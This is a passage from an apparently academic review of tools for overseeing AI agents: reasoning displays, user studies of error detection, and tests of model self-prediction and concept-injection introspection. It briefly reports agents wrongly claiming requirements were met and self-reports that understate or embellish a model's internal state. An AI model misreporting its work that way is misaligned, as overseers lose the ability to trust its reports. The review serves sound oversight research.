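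For the third study, the researchers linked the checklist to the full trace and compared this new interface with the ordinary display. Twelve new participants judged four outputs with each. They were right 77 percent of the time with the new interface and 73 percent with the ordinary display. The published figures imply that they accepted 11 of the 24 wrong outputs with each interface, so the new one did not help them catch more errors. It did help them find errors sooner, in an average of 230 seconds instead of 271.

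The new interface also made people more confident when they were wrong. Those who accepted a wrong output rated their confidence at 4.82 out of 7, compared with 3.64 for the ordinary display. The checklist may have contributed to this by making the agent's mistakes more convincing. It faithfully showed what the agent reported, so a requirement that the agent wrongly reported as met still got a green tick.

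Suh, Zhang and colleagues (2026) come closer to displaying a search tree in *Atlas*. Their program is for scientists who leave an agent to do research for hours. It draws the agent's run as a tree of the directions it pursued, postponed or ruled out, with its reasons for each choice. The tree could show, for instance, that the agent narrowed six models to two before running its experiments.

Fourteen researchers reviewed one long run with Atlas and another in an ordinary chat workspace, both of which contained the complete transcript. Participants reported that Atlas made the agent's decisions clearer and the work much less demanding. These are ratings, and the Magentic-UI study shows that confidence can rise without a matching rise in accuracy. The Tug of War agent's branches contain predicted states and values that a person or a script can check. Atlas's branches show the directions and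 reasons that the agent recorded, so they can't show whether those reasons determined the choice.

*When the Chain Breaks* (2026) reports that users could find wrong steps in a long reasoning trace and diagnose their causes more effectively with an interactive display that includes a graph of the reasoning than with plain text. But the program also looks for errors automatically, and its warnings may have helped more than the graph. *Interactive Reasoning* (2025) turns a trace into a tree that users can edit. All participants valued being able to review the reasoning before the answer, though the paper adds that a tree may be unnecessary for simple or unimportant questions.

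Another proposal is to involve people while the agent works. *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026) divides an agent's work into small actions that users can inspect and change. In a 16-person comparison with an ordinary agent, taking part affected both people's understanding of the task and the results. The paper concludes that oversight requires this kind of participation and that better review afterwards won't be enough. But in the experiment by He and colleagues, participation often made the results worse.

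Following an agent's reasoning also takes time that people may not want to spend. In interviews with software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), one person said that following an agent too closely turns a user into "more of a maintainer of AI". The paper concludes that displayed reasoning helps with oversight only if people can keep up with it and understand it. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) cites a comparison of ways to oversee computer-use agents, which found that the choice of method had more effect on how often users encountered problematic actions than on how well they could correct them.

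Future studies of tree displays could use the method from *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), which planted defects in an agent's programming work, some obvious and some silent. The study separately measured how careful people thought they had been, what they did to check the work, and whether they dealt with the defect. Using this method with Atlas would show whether the researchers who felt better informed also found more of the agent's bad decisions.

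### Models that predict their own behaviour

A language model can also describe itself, for example by saying whether it would choose the safer of two options. Such a statement may come from general knowledge about language models, much of which is in the training data. To find out whether a model knows something about itself in particular, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, compared its predictions with those of another model:

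1. Record how model A responds to many prompts.
2. Train A to predict features of its own responses, such as whether it would favour a short-term or a long-term option.
3. Train model B on the same record of A's behaviour.
4. Ask both what A would do with new prompts.

If A had learned only from the record, B should have predicted A's behaviour about as well as A did. A did better, which suggests that it used information about itself that was not in the record. A also still predicted itself accurately after the researchers trained it further to change its behaviour. But the researchers got these results only on simple tasks, not on the more complex ones they tried.

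The advantage doesn't prove that A stores a self-model, because A may work out its likely response in its activations and then report a feature of that response. This would be more like running a copy of an agent forward, as Chung and colleagues did in Sokoban, than consulting a description of the agent. The difference hardly matters to someone who needs only the prediction.

### Planted concepts

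In tests that Anthropic first published in 2025, researchers changed a model's activations and asked whether it noticed. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the method, called concept injection. The researchers find a pattern of activations that represents a concept, such as text in capital letters. They tell the model that they may plant a "thought" in its activations, add the pattern in only some trials, and ask whether the model detects anything.

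Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected and named the planted concept about 20 percent of the time, with almost no false alarms, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026). In the successful trials, the model reported an injection before it had mentioned the concept. This order matters because a planted pattern for "bread" could simply push the model to talk about bread, and the model could then infer from its own text that something was wrong. Bread also has no obvious connection with the concept of an injection, so the pattern would not obviously push the model to report one.

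The paper also warns against believing every detail the model adds. In one trial, Claude Opus 4.1 described the planted concept as "overly intense", which may be an embellishment prompted by the wording of the question. A self-report can therefore correctly identify that a concept is present but describe it unreliably.

Other researchers have found similar effects in models that anyone can download. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* lists a 2025 replication by Vogel in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. *Latent Introspection* (2026) found that such models deny an injection by default in their text, but the scores they give to possible next words contain signs of it. The signal weakens in the final layers. So a model's text can understate what its activations contain, much as Leela's network sometimes finds a winning move in an earlier layer but plays another.

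The main dispute is about what the models detect. An injection might simply make a model more inclined to answer "yes" to any question. Trials without an injection can't rule this out, because nothing disturbs the model in those trials. Godet addressed this in 2025 with a task without yes-or-no answers, and the model still did better than chance.

A second, stronger criticism is that the model may detect only that something is unusual, without identifying its own activations as the source. *Latent Introspection* cites work in which models that passed the detection test could not reliably distinguish a change to their activations from a matching change to their input text. Lederman and Mahowald (2026) examined a similar explanation, that altering a model's activations makes the text look odd to it. Detecting that something is odd may still be useful as a warning, but it is a much weaker ability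 than knowing one's own state.

Training can greatly improve on the low detection rate in the original tests. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* cites a 2026 study by Rivera and Africa in which a small amount of extra training raised detection to as much as 95.5 percent, with no false alarms. The trained models named 71.2 percent of concepts that had not appeared in the training. These results don't show that the models would report other facts about themselves more accurately, such as why they chose an answer.

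### Whether self-reports help people

None of these tests measured whether a model's self-reports help people predict its behavior. Binder and colleagues scored the models' own predictions, and the injection tests measured whether a model detects a change that researchers have made to it. People who use a language model are likely to want to know whether it will delete a file without asking, or whether it can finish a task. They seldom need to know whether a concept is active in its network.

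For short questions, people can often find out what a model will do by running it, which is quick and more reliable than asking it to predict itself. A self-prediction would be more valuable before a long or risky task, when a trial run would take a lot of time or computation or could do damage. But such tasks are complex, and Binder and colleagues did not find an advantage for self-prediction on complex tasks.

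An experiment could have an agent state, before starting a task, which actions it would take without permission and where it would probably fail. One group of people would read the statement, another would read records of the agent's past work, and both would predict what the agent does next. The comparison is necessary because a fluent self-description could raise people's confidence without giving them any information they couldn't get from the records.
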